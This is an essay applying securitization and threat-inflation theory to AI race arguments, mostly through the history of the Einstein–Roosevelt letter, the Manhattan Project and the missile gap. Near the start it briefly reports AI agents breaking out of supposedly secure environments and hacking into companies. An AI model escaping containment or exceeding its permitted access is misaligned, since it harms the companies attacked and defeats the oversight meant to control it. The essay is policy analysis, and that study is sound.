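# When Warnings About Dangerous AI Become Arguments for Building It Faster

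## How a warning becomes a reason for emergency measures

People who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) regularly publish evidence that it can do something dangerous. A company may report that its newest model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, can break into computer networks. An outside laboratory may find that a model gives real help with making a virus. Such tests, disclosures and releases are capability demonstrations. A government can respond with restraint, through safety rules, delays or treaties. It can also spend more on the same technology, remove rules on the companies that make it, or try to keep rivals from getting it.

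Political scientists studied how alarm turns into emergency policy long before AI, mostly in the Cold War and the war on terror. One result was securitization theory, which describes how a society comes to treat an issue as a matter of survival. Another was research on threat inflation, which examines when leaders overstate a danger and why the public believes them.

Both responses to a warning appeared in the American press in September 2026. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) drew that conclusion from these events. Hyams once ran the jobs site Indeed and sits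 on the board of a political committee that supports AI guardrails.

Five days earlier Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, had warned of a different danger, that Americans would panic, slow down and lose the race to China. Thiessen did not call AI harmless. The column argues that falling behind in AI would be even worse than falling behind in the nuclear arms race, because better AI builds better AI and a country that loses its lead may never recover it. (Thiessen took this point from Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a defence company that makes AI-driven systems.) On that reasoning, each new sign of AI's power is another reason to build it faster.

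### The parts of securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard form of securitization theory in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They wrote it to counter a trend of the 1990s, when many scholars wanted to extend the word "security" beyond armies to poverty, human rights and the environment, assuming that more security is always better. Wæver had doubted that assumption in a 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He argued that the word still brings to mind a threat and a defence against it, and that it gives the state the leading role, which is "not always an improvement".

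Wæver borrowed the idea of the speech act from the philosophy of language. Some statements, such as a promise, a bet or "I do" at a wedding, are actions in themselves. The word "security" works the same way. An official who applies it to a development moves that development out of ordinary politics and claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver recognized that the people who run a state can easily use this right for their own purposes.

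Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to securitization theory, lists the theory's parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is most often a state, but it can be an industry, a religious community, an animal species or the climate. The actor asks for extraordinary measures, meaning steps outside the normal rules, such as emergency powers or force. The declaration is only a securitizing move until an audience accepts both the threat to existence and the need for the measures. Securitization happens when the audience accepts both.

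Most public problems never lead to emergency measures. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, and governments deal with traffic deaths through ordinary politics. After 11 September 2001, they responded to terrorism by conducting mass surveillance, suspending civil rights and going to war.

The 1998 book is vague about who the audience is, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the research that followed. A leader may face several audiences with different powers. Tony Blair never won over the British public on the invasion of Iraq, but he won the vote he needed in Parliament. In AI policy, the audience that can grant the power is often small. A new limit on chip exports requires the consent of some officials and perhaps a president, and the public may hardly notice. It is also not always easy to tell when an audience has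 accepted a claim. A change in policy is one practical sign, though policies change gradually.

### From humanity to the nation

This scheme leaves open who or what needs protection. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) extended it to macrosecuritization, which is securitization above the level of the state. Macrosecuritization of AI treats the technology as a threat to all of humanity, while national securitization treats it as a threat to one nation, usually from a named rival. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a well-known statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, classify this statement as macrosecuritization.

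Buzan and Wæver argue that states easily cast each other as threats, but that it is hard to get people to listen to warnings of a danger to the whole world. Humanity also lacks the clear "other" against which a nation can define itself. No authority can act for humanity, so a global alarm depends on agreement among the great powers. According to the political scientist Nathan Sears, their rivalry is the main reason past attempts failed.

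How people describe a danger also affects how they respond to it. Suppose a test shows that a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Officials who follow a threat logic look for the enemy who will use it, stress urgency, and ask for secrecy and exceptions to the usual rules. Under a risk logic, they look for the conditions that make harm possible and add safety margins, such as safeguards in the model, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and routine supervision. In normal politics, they would weigh the model's dangers against its benefits. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who adapt this division from earlier work on security, prefer the risk logic for AI because it suits long-term planning and cooperation between countries.

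Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a politics of risk could spread security measures further than anyone intended, because risks are everywhere and never quite end, whereas a threat is specific and may pass. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet. They also doubt that making humanity the thing to be protected, instead of the state, changes much in practice. Governments that set out to protect humanity may keep the habits of national security, and powerful states may pass off their own interests as everyone's.

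A demonstration that a technology is dangerous becomes an argument for building it faster once someone adds that a rival might have it first. People then see the rival as the danger and the nation as what needs protecting.

| | Danger to humanity | Danger to the nation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The model can do serious harm | The same |
| Source of the danger | The technology, whoever holds it | A rival who might hold it first |
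| Referent object | Humanity | The nation |
| Audience | Several governments at once | One government |
| Measures that follow | Limits on everyone, including one's own side | Speed at home, obstacles for the rival |

The step is easy to miss because the evidence stays the same. The right-hand column also depends on the rival being close to having the technology, and on the world being safer if one's own side has it first. No test of a model can establish either claim, though sometimes both are true. If the danger is a hostile government that uses AI to attack power grids, who has the tool matters a great deal, and the defenders may well need it early. The makers' nationality matters much less if the danger is a system that escapes their control.

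A national framing can also benefit everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that orders AI companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that China cannot copy them. The same protections keep out criminals and terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the world's risk of a biological attack fell. The two scholars say a national framing can also do harm, because competition makes states less careful and agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, a country might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead. They conclude that the referent object, meaning whatever is to be protected, matters less than how people frame the threat and which measures they choose.

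Rivals also hear these arguments. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which then arms itself, leaving both less safe. Weapons are the usual cause, but Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, notes that rhetoric can contribute. A small example is *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*. The Chinese experts in the article saw a single aim, containing China, behind both the American calls to slow AI down and the refusals to do so. The newspaper has an obvious stake in that interpretation, but if Chinese officials share it, an American appeal for restraint will do little to reassure them.

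### When is a threat inflated?

Securitization theory deliberately sets aside whether a threat is real. An issue becomes a security issue when an actor and an audience agree to treat it as one, so the theory describes true and false alarms in the same terms. Traditional security scholars object that this takes real threats too lightly, while other critics argue that some problems, such as climate change, deserve emergency treatment. These objections have particular force for AI, because much of the public argument is about whether the danger exists.

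Research on threat inflation supplies the missing test. Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, likewise take a disinterested analysis as the yardstick, though they concede that many scholars find this definition imperfect. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, makes it more usable. Studying the American case for war with Iraq, Kaufmann names four signs, any of which is enough:

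- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- The speaker assumes the worst on a whole series of questions that have little to do with each other.
- The speaker applies a double standard to evidence and accepts alarming reports more readily than reassuring ones.
- The argument is circular. Officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence of his weapons, and his weapons as evidence of his hostility.

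Only the first sign requires a view of the facts. An outsider can look for the other three in the argument itself. This helps with AI, because experts disagree greatly and many of the best-informed work for the companies building it.

Realist scholars stress that this test has limits, because leaders cannot see a rival's plans and have good reason to prepare for the worst. An estimate that looks absurd in hindsight may have been reasonable when it was made, and at the time nobody may be able to say which estimates are too extreme to be plausible. One therefore has to judge a warning both by what its author could have known and by what turned out to be true.

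### Why inflation can work in a democracy

Kaufmann set out to explain why democratic checks on exaggeration failed in the debate over invading Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Voters should examine the case for a war closely because they bear its costs, and a free press, independent experts and an opposition party should expose weak arguments.

Secrecy was part of how the warning about Iraq became a reason for war. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate but held back forty caveats and dissents. One came from State Department analysts, who did not believe that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for nuclear weapons. The public could not read the dissents until July 2003, after the invasion. With AI, much of the secret information belongs to companies, which mostly decide what to publish about their models.

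Americans believed the claims about Iraq's weapons partly because of secrecy and partly because they deferred to the president, who speaks on foreign threats with an authority that outside critics lack, however good their evidence. The press, the experts and the opposition failed to compensate for this, and the shock of 11 September had left the public less sceptical than usual. In early 2004, after a year of fruitless searches, 57 percent of Americans still thought that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

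Kaufmann's remaining factor is the most relevant to AI. Before 2002 the American debate was about whether Iraq would attack its neighbours, and most experts thought containment was working. Instead of trying to win that debate, the administration asked whether Hussein might attack Americans at home. Few people had settled views on this, and no politician wanted to vouch for Hussein's intentions. Many supporters of containment came to support war.

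The mechanism comes from voting theory. A faction that keeps losing on one question can raise a second question that splits the majority. Kaufmann notes that this can work even on people who understand what is happening, because once they agree that the new question matters more, they have little choice but to vote on it. Shifting the debate from the technology to a rival has the same structure. A majority may favour strict rules for AI companies, but some of those people may change sides when asked whether China should be allowed to win.

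Some people's jobs also depend on a threat. An agency set up to fight one needs it to remain serious, Rosenberg observes, and officials face worse consequences for doing too little than for doing too much. Hardly anyone has an equally strong reason to play a threat down. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, attributes the American habit of exaggerating threats ultimately to the country's power, which gives its leaders the opportunity to pursue expansive goals abroad.

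Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations of threat inflation into four families, and in three of them leaders may sincerely believe their own warnings. Realists point to uncertainty. Constructivists point to national identity and culture, which shape what people find threatening. Psychologists point to errors of reasoning, above all the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and one's own by circumstances. Leaders who reason this way think a rival is arming because it is aggressive, but that their own country is arming because the rival left it no choice. Only the fourth family, domestic politics, centres on electoral, bureaucratic or financial interests. Rosenberg keeps the term "threat inflation" for deliberate exaggeration and calls the honest version "threat emphasis", but warns that the honest version can get out of hand as well.

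### Bootleggers, Baptists and the capture of a warning

Economists use the term regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their advantage, chiefly because rules can keep competitors out. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since it was created in 1938.

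Bruce Yandle, another American economist, explained in 1983 how rules of this sort win public support. In his example, Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted it because it closed their lawful competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for a ban that also made the bootleggers money, and the two groups never needed to meet.

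Critics of AI regulation often use this story. In their version, the researchers who ask for a licensing system are the Baptists, and the large companies that could afford a licence more easily than their smaller competitors are the bootleggers. Their suspicion is fair, but it applies equally to policies that speed up AI development, because a company that sells chips, weapons or AI models to a government also gains when the public is frightened of a rival country.

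Yandle's Baptists at least got the Sunday closing laws they wanted. A person who issues a warning can fare worse, because someone may use the evidence in it to support a policy that serves an interest but does not reduce the danger the warning was about. A warning is captured only when both conditions hold. A locksmith profits from news of a burglary, but this is not capture, because the locks still keep burglars out. Profit is a reason to look closely at a policy, but only examining the danger itself can show whether the policy helps.

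### Five questions for each case

The same five questions can be put to a physicist's letter of 1939 and to an AI company's report of 2026:

1. What did the demonstration or the evidence show?
2. Who restated it, and to what audience?
3. For what policy did they use it?
4. Who gained?
5. Was the threat real, on the evidence of the time and in the light of what followed?

On the third question, two of the three recurring results are faster development and deregulation. Faster development means more money and fewer delays for frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time), or a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Deregulation means that a government repeals safety rules or prevents new ones. In the United States, the federal government can do this through preemption, in which federal law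 overrides state laws.

The third result is an effort to hold back rivals. Export controls limit foreign sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Governments and companies may also act against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, or against foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any of these policies might reduce the original danger. Holding back a rival, for instance, could give the leading country time to be careful, if it uses the time that way.

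It also matters what the author of a warning wanted. In 1947 President Harry Truman described communism as a global danger to win money for Greece and Turkey. Republicans then used the logic of his warning to demand aid for the Nationalists in China's civil war. Truman thought this would be "pouring money down a rat hole", Rosenberg recounts, but in 1948 he had to approve it to save his plans for Europe. The physicists who warned President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium in 1939, by contrast, wanted American research to go faster. When an author asks for speed from the start, nobody has to take over the warning, and the question is whether speed was the right response to the danger.

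## The 1939 letter to Roosevelt and the atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists soon saw that each splitting, or fission, might release particles that split more atoms, and that such a chain reaction would give off enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, first tried to keep this knowledge from Germany by persuading colleagues not to publish. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Katja Grace's finding that these efforts had limited or ambiguous success. Szilard then turned to the American government. Six years later the United States had an atomic bomb and Germany was not close to building one. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI now invoke this history.

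### What the letter asked for

Szilard needed a famous name on the letter, and Albert Einstein signed it. Einstein also helped to write and revise it and to decide how it should reach the president, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

In a letter dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now looked almost certain (Einstein, 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*). He called a bomb "conceivable", though "much less certain". A bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. The letter ended with its evidence about Germany, which was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating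 the American experiments.

Einstein suggested that someone the president trusted keep in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore and find money for experiments, partly from private donors. He did not ask the government to build a bomb. None of Kaufmann's four signs of threat inflation appears in the letter. Einstein separated what was likely from what was only possible, and did not claim that Germany was building a weapon.

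The warning became blunter on its way to the president. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt's, took it to the White House on 11 October. Roosevelt worried about the cost at first but was persuaded over breakfast the next day, according to *Einstein's Letter*, part of the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project. In the Nuclear Museum's account, Roosevelt told Sachs that the aim was to see that "the Nazis don't blow us up".

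Roosevelt had accepted that the threat was real, but the government did very little about it. He set up a Uranium Committee, which received $6,000 for research. On 1 November its members reported that uranium might yield bombs far more destructive than anything known. The Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014) recounts that Roosevelt wanted to keep the report on file, where it stayed for months. Many Americans wanted to stay out of Europe's war, and leading scientists doubted that anyone could finish a bomb in time to affect it. One early calculation suggested that a bomb might need as much as 30 tons of uranium. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush took charge of the work and barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, which shut out the refugees who had raised the alarm.

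### The British report of 1941

By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had decided that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely soon. Wellerstein (2014) argues in *A bomb without Einstein?* that if that judgment had stood, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. The push to go further came from Britain, where two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had done theoretical work suggesting that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that splits easily.

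A British government committee code-named MAUD took up their idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They now thought about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant to extract it would cost about £5 million and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

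A draft of the MAUD report reached Bush in July 1941, days after a disappointing report from the American National Academy of Sciences. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the draft was influential because it contained actual plans for a bomb, by scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt respected. It also reminded the Americans that scientists in Germany had discovered fission almost three years earlier.

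James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's closest colleagues, had wanted to postpone work on uranium until after the war, but he changed his mind in September. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." Roosevelt gave tentative approval to build a bomb in January 1942, the month after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Army took over construction that year. The Manhattan Project, as it became known, eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

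By then the case for the bomb no longer depended on Hitler. The MAUD Committee had written that even if the war ended first, the effort would not be wasted, "since no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon. The only exception was complete disarmament, which the committee thought unlikely.

The physicist Arthur Compton had written something similar in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, prepared for the National Academy in May 1941. He warned against letting an enemy be first, but also looked ahead to a struggle of "a decade or more" in which the United States should gain the lead. He proposed a review after six months to check whether the experiments were succeeding, but did not suggest stopping if Germany turned out to have no bomb programme.

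Historians disagree about how much the 1939 letter mattered. Not Even Past, a history site, calls it a "master plan" for the Manhattan Project, and the Nuclear Museum calls it "vital". Wellerstein counters that Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter, that a body like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway, and that the committee mostly produced reports. The dates support Wellerstein, since American work moved slowly for almost two years after the letter and sped up within months of the MAUD report.

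### What the Allies believed about Germany

The fear of 1939 was reasonable. Fission was a German discovery, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) reports that the German government had started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports at a secret conference in Berlin in April 1939. Einstein's clue about the Czechoslovak mines was therefore a sign of a real programme. The Allies later learned that Germany was collecting heavy water, a rare form of water. According to The New York Review of Books, nobody could think of any use for it except to cause a chain reaction.

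By 1942, the fear of a German bomb went beyond the evidence. In June, Compton, who now ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that German scientists were as capable as the Americans and as aware of the possibilities.

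The Germans did know the same physics as the Americans. But at about that time they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, and that the Americans were very unlikely to manage one either. American fear of a German bomb peaked just as the Americans became confident that they could build their own. Wellerstein thinks Compton's alarm was sincere but also self-serving, because it supported the faster programme Compton wanted.

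By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that reports of German uranium stocks and of early German interest "must be explained away" before the Allies could ignore the danger. This comes close to the double standard on Kaufmann's list, because Groves gave a few alarming reports more weight than a long absence of evidence. But he had a serious argument, since spies can miss a hidden factory and the Allies might have lost London if they were wrong.

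The Army had meanwhile set up the Alsos mission, a small unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the front through Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes its findings. Two Italian physicists thought the Germans would need at least a decade to build a bomb. In Paris, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said they had made little progress. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the mission reached Strasbourg, where its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in research on reactors.

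Groves was not convinced until the following spring, when the mission captured about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near the German town of Stassfurt. He then told the Army's chief of staff that this seemed to rule out a German bomb in that war. In August, British microphones recorded the captured German physicists' shock at the news from Hiroshima.

None of this makes the 1939 warning a mistake. Someone who knew only the facts of that year had to weigh two possible errors. A needless programme would waste money and the time of good physicists, but if the Allies did nothing and Hitler got the bomb, they might lose the war. Even a small chance of that justified spending a few thousand dollars in 1939, and a great deal more after the MAUD report. Einstein later said that he would have "never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail, but nobody, including the Germans, could have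 known that in 1939.

This defence leaves out how the Allied programme helped to create the danger it guarded against. Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the bomb effort from British discussions of the MAUD report, according to the Department of Energy, and Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project. A defender can answer that the bomb was coming anyway, since the MAUD Committee thought its methods would occur to "any capable physicist". That is a good argument that someone would have built a bomb eventually, but a weaker argument that they would have built it as soon.

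### Why the project did not stop

The purpose of the project had begun to change long before Strasbourg. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis would shift if the target were Japan instead of Germany. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he told some of them that "we had been in a serious race". As Wellerstein observes, the German threat now served to justify money the project had already spent.

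On 23 April 1945, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) gave two reasons for the bomb, neither of which depended on German uranium research. He expected it to win the war more quickly and save American lives, and he wrote that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer".

The way the government organized the work also made it hard to stop. A single Military Policy Committee of scientists and officers, with Groves as its executive, was in charge of both making the bombs and planning their use. Its members had much more reason to ask how soon the bombs would be ready than whether they were still needed.

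Groves had needed the Alsos mission to find out whether a rival had the bomb, but he came to use even Alsos to hold back future rivals. By February 1945 it was trying to keep German scientists and materials out of Soviet hands. On 15 March, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant north of Berlin that lay in the planned Soviet zone. In April American troops cut across the path of the French army, an ally, to reach a German laboratory first.

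Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when Germany ceased to be the target. He wrote later that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", though Wellerstein notes that he may have had other reasons too. The other scientists stayed while the war with Japan continued.

Szilard tried to change the policy from inside. In March 1945 Einstein wrote Roosevelt another letter, introducing Szilard. Einstein complained of a lack of "adequate contact" between the scientists and the cabinet members who made policy, as Jardine recounts in *Counterfactual Bomb*. He and Szilard had asked for such contact in 1939. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could see him.

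In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that any international agreement would need. It proposed showing the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four leading physicists, including Compton, advised the government that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", a phrase that CounterPunch's *Einstein’s Atomic Regrets* (2019) quotes.

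In July Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had received public terms and refused to surrender. About seventy of his Chicago colleagues signed. The petition did not reach President Harry Truman before American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

By then the scientists behind the warning had no influence over what it had started. The Army and the weapons laboratories had gained a permanent role, and the United States had a monopoly on the bomb that lasted four years. Officials had mostly replaced the German threat with new reasons for the bomb, so "capture" better describes what they did with the letter after the war, when they slipped copies into many early copies of the Smyth Report, the government's public account of the project. Wellerstein describes this use of the name of Einstein, a famous pacifist, as self-justification.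 The letter had warned about a German bomb, and it now helped to excuse the atomic bombing of Japan, which had no such weapon.

### The attempt to make the bomb humanity's problem

Mian and Pelopidas (2022) stress that those who set the world on the path to nuclear weapons understood from the beginning that it could end in catastrophe. In a memo on 23 April 1945, Groves described the bomb as protection for the nation. Two days later, Stimson warned Truman that it might one day destroy modern civilization.

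U.S. officials briefly considered Stimson's view after the war, in what theorists would now call an attempt at macrosecuritization. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, developed much of the plan.

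The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority should own the uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. The same mines and plants can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors can never be sure what a country intends. Under the proposal, a country that opened its own mine or plant would reveal its intentions by that act alone, and the others would have time to respond.

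Truman gave the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who presented a changed version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch said the world faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*). His version added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

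Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He wanted all countries to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which were all American, before discussing controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

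Each government spoke in the name of humanity but proposed steps in an order that suited itself. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its research while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, point to the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

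The behaviour of both countries makes it doubtful that a fairer plan would have succeeded. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, months before any plan existed, and it produced a bomb in August 1949. According to a dissertation by Houghton, American experts had thought 1953 the earliest probable date. They had also misjudged the German programme earlier, believing it was ahead of their own when it was behind.

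### Lock-in

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on the work of Nathan Sears. It offers two explanations for why nuclear weapons were developed and have persisted.

One account draws on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology. A society can change course easily while a technology is new, but it does not yet agree on the harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and institutions depend on the technology that changing course is hard. In 1945 and 1946 many scientists and some politicians wanted international control of the bomb. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb.

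The other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, though a major war would be far more destructive. This trade-off looks good in any given year but terrible over centuries, because deterrence will eventually fail. The people who benefit today, however, leave most of that risk to later generations. Rendall (2022) likewise holds that states cannot rely on deterrence for ever, and compares nuclear war with asteroids and pandemics. The 2026 article suggests that the same may happen with climate engineering and possibly with AI.

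The first explanation fits the record well, although the trap was in place before the debates of 1946. The MAUD Committee recognized in 1941 that no country would want to be without the bomb once another might have it. By November 1944, when Goudsmit opened the files in Strasbourg, the United States had the factories, the budget and a general whose task was to finish the weapon. Stimson and the Franck Report described the danger accurately before the first bomb fell, so ignorance was not the main obstacle either.

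The second explanation accounts for why the weapons remained but does little to explain why anyone built them. In 1945 the Americans wanted to end a war, and deterrence became the main argument for the bomb only later. Defenders of deterrence can point out that no two great powers have fought a full-scale war since. Lock-in still allowed some agreements. In 1968 the two superpowers backed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible only once each could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb out of other hands.

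The best time to stop was in the nine months between the discovery in Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic bomb and the bombing of Hiroshima, before any rival had seen that the bomb worked. Secrecy rules kept the scientists who wanted a pause from saying so in public, and almost everyone else first heard of the bomb when the United States used it.

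## The missile gap, 1957–1961

Once the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, American officials had to estimate how many Soviet aircraft and missiles could carry it to the United States, and for most of the 1950s they had very little information from inside the country. They overestimated first the bombers and then the missiles. The "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Later analysis put the number that summer at 4.

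### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at the Soviet Aviation Day display in Moscow counted ten of a new long-range bomber, which Americans called the Bison, followed by two groups of nine. Air Force intelligence officers reasoned that the Soviet Union must have built about twice as many as it had shown. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collection on the missile gap. Some analysts later suspected that the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed it.

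The display seemed to support a calculation that analysts were already making. They knew that one plant in Moscow made all the Bisons, and could work out its floor space from wartime German photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster, and that a second plant would follow. From this they projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American studies had also concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its likely targets. Because analysts were sure that it wanted to destroy them, they accepted any evidence that fitted this aim.

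The Air Force's funding was at stake as well as its reputation. A large Soviet bomber fleet was the best argument for a large American one, and for giving the Air Force a bigger share of the defence budget than the Army or Navy. The Air Force pressed for faster production of its new bomber, the B-52, and manufacturers eventually built almost 750.

CIA economists under Ed Proctor found the Air Force's mistake. They were used to reading serial numbers on Soviet factory goods, and they applied the same method to tail numbers in photographs of Bison bombers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The plant was therefore making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and they also found no sign of the extra bombers or the factories to build them.

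The intelligence agencies dropped their high bomber forecasts in late 1957, after the Soviet Union showed it could build a long-range missile. Kaplan argues that the missile let them keep the assumption behind those forecasts, which was that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to destroy American air bases. The agencies now expected that force to consist of missiles instead of bombers.

### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

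On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch was a psychological shock to the American public, as Ryan and Keeley recall in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*.

Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had powerful rockets. American analysts thought that the satellite's launch rocket used the same main stages as the Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), so a country that could launch one could probably launch the other. But a warhead has to be steered much more precisely than a satellite, as the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) noted. A single launch also did not show how many missiles Soviet factories could make or crews could keep ready to fire. A CIA briefing paper, *Soviet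 ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), records that intelligence agencies moved up the likely date of the first working Soviet ICBMs from 1960–1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

In the spring of 1957, the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, commissioned several studies of fallout shelters. The Security Resources Panel, a group of scientists and businessmen led by H. Rowan Gaither and later Robert Sprague, widened its study to the defence of the whole country against nuclear attack. On 7 November, four days after the launch of a second and much heavier Sputnik, the panel presented *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither Report.

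The panel wanted the government to protect the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) from surprise attack and to increase the nation's striking power. It also proposed larger forces for limited wars, stronger air defences, work on missile defence, and a national programme of fallout shelters. President Dwight Eisenhower first asked how much of the national income Americans would accept spending on all this. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows that he also worried about having to impose controls on the economy. He had asked Congress for $39.5 billion for defence that year, and Congress had cut the request.

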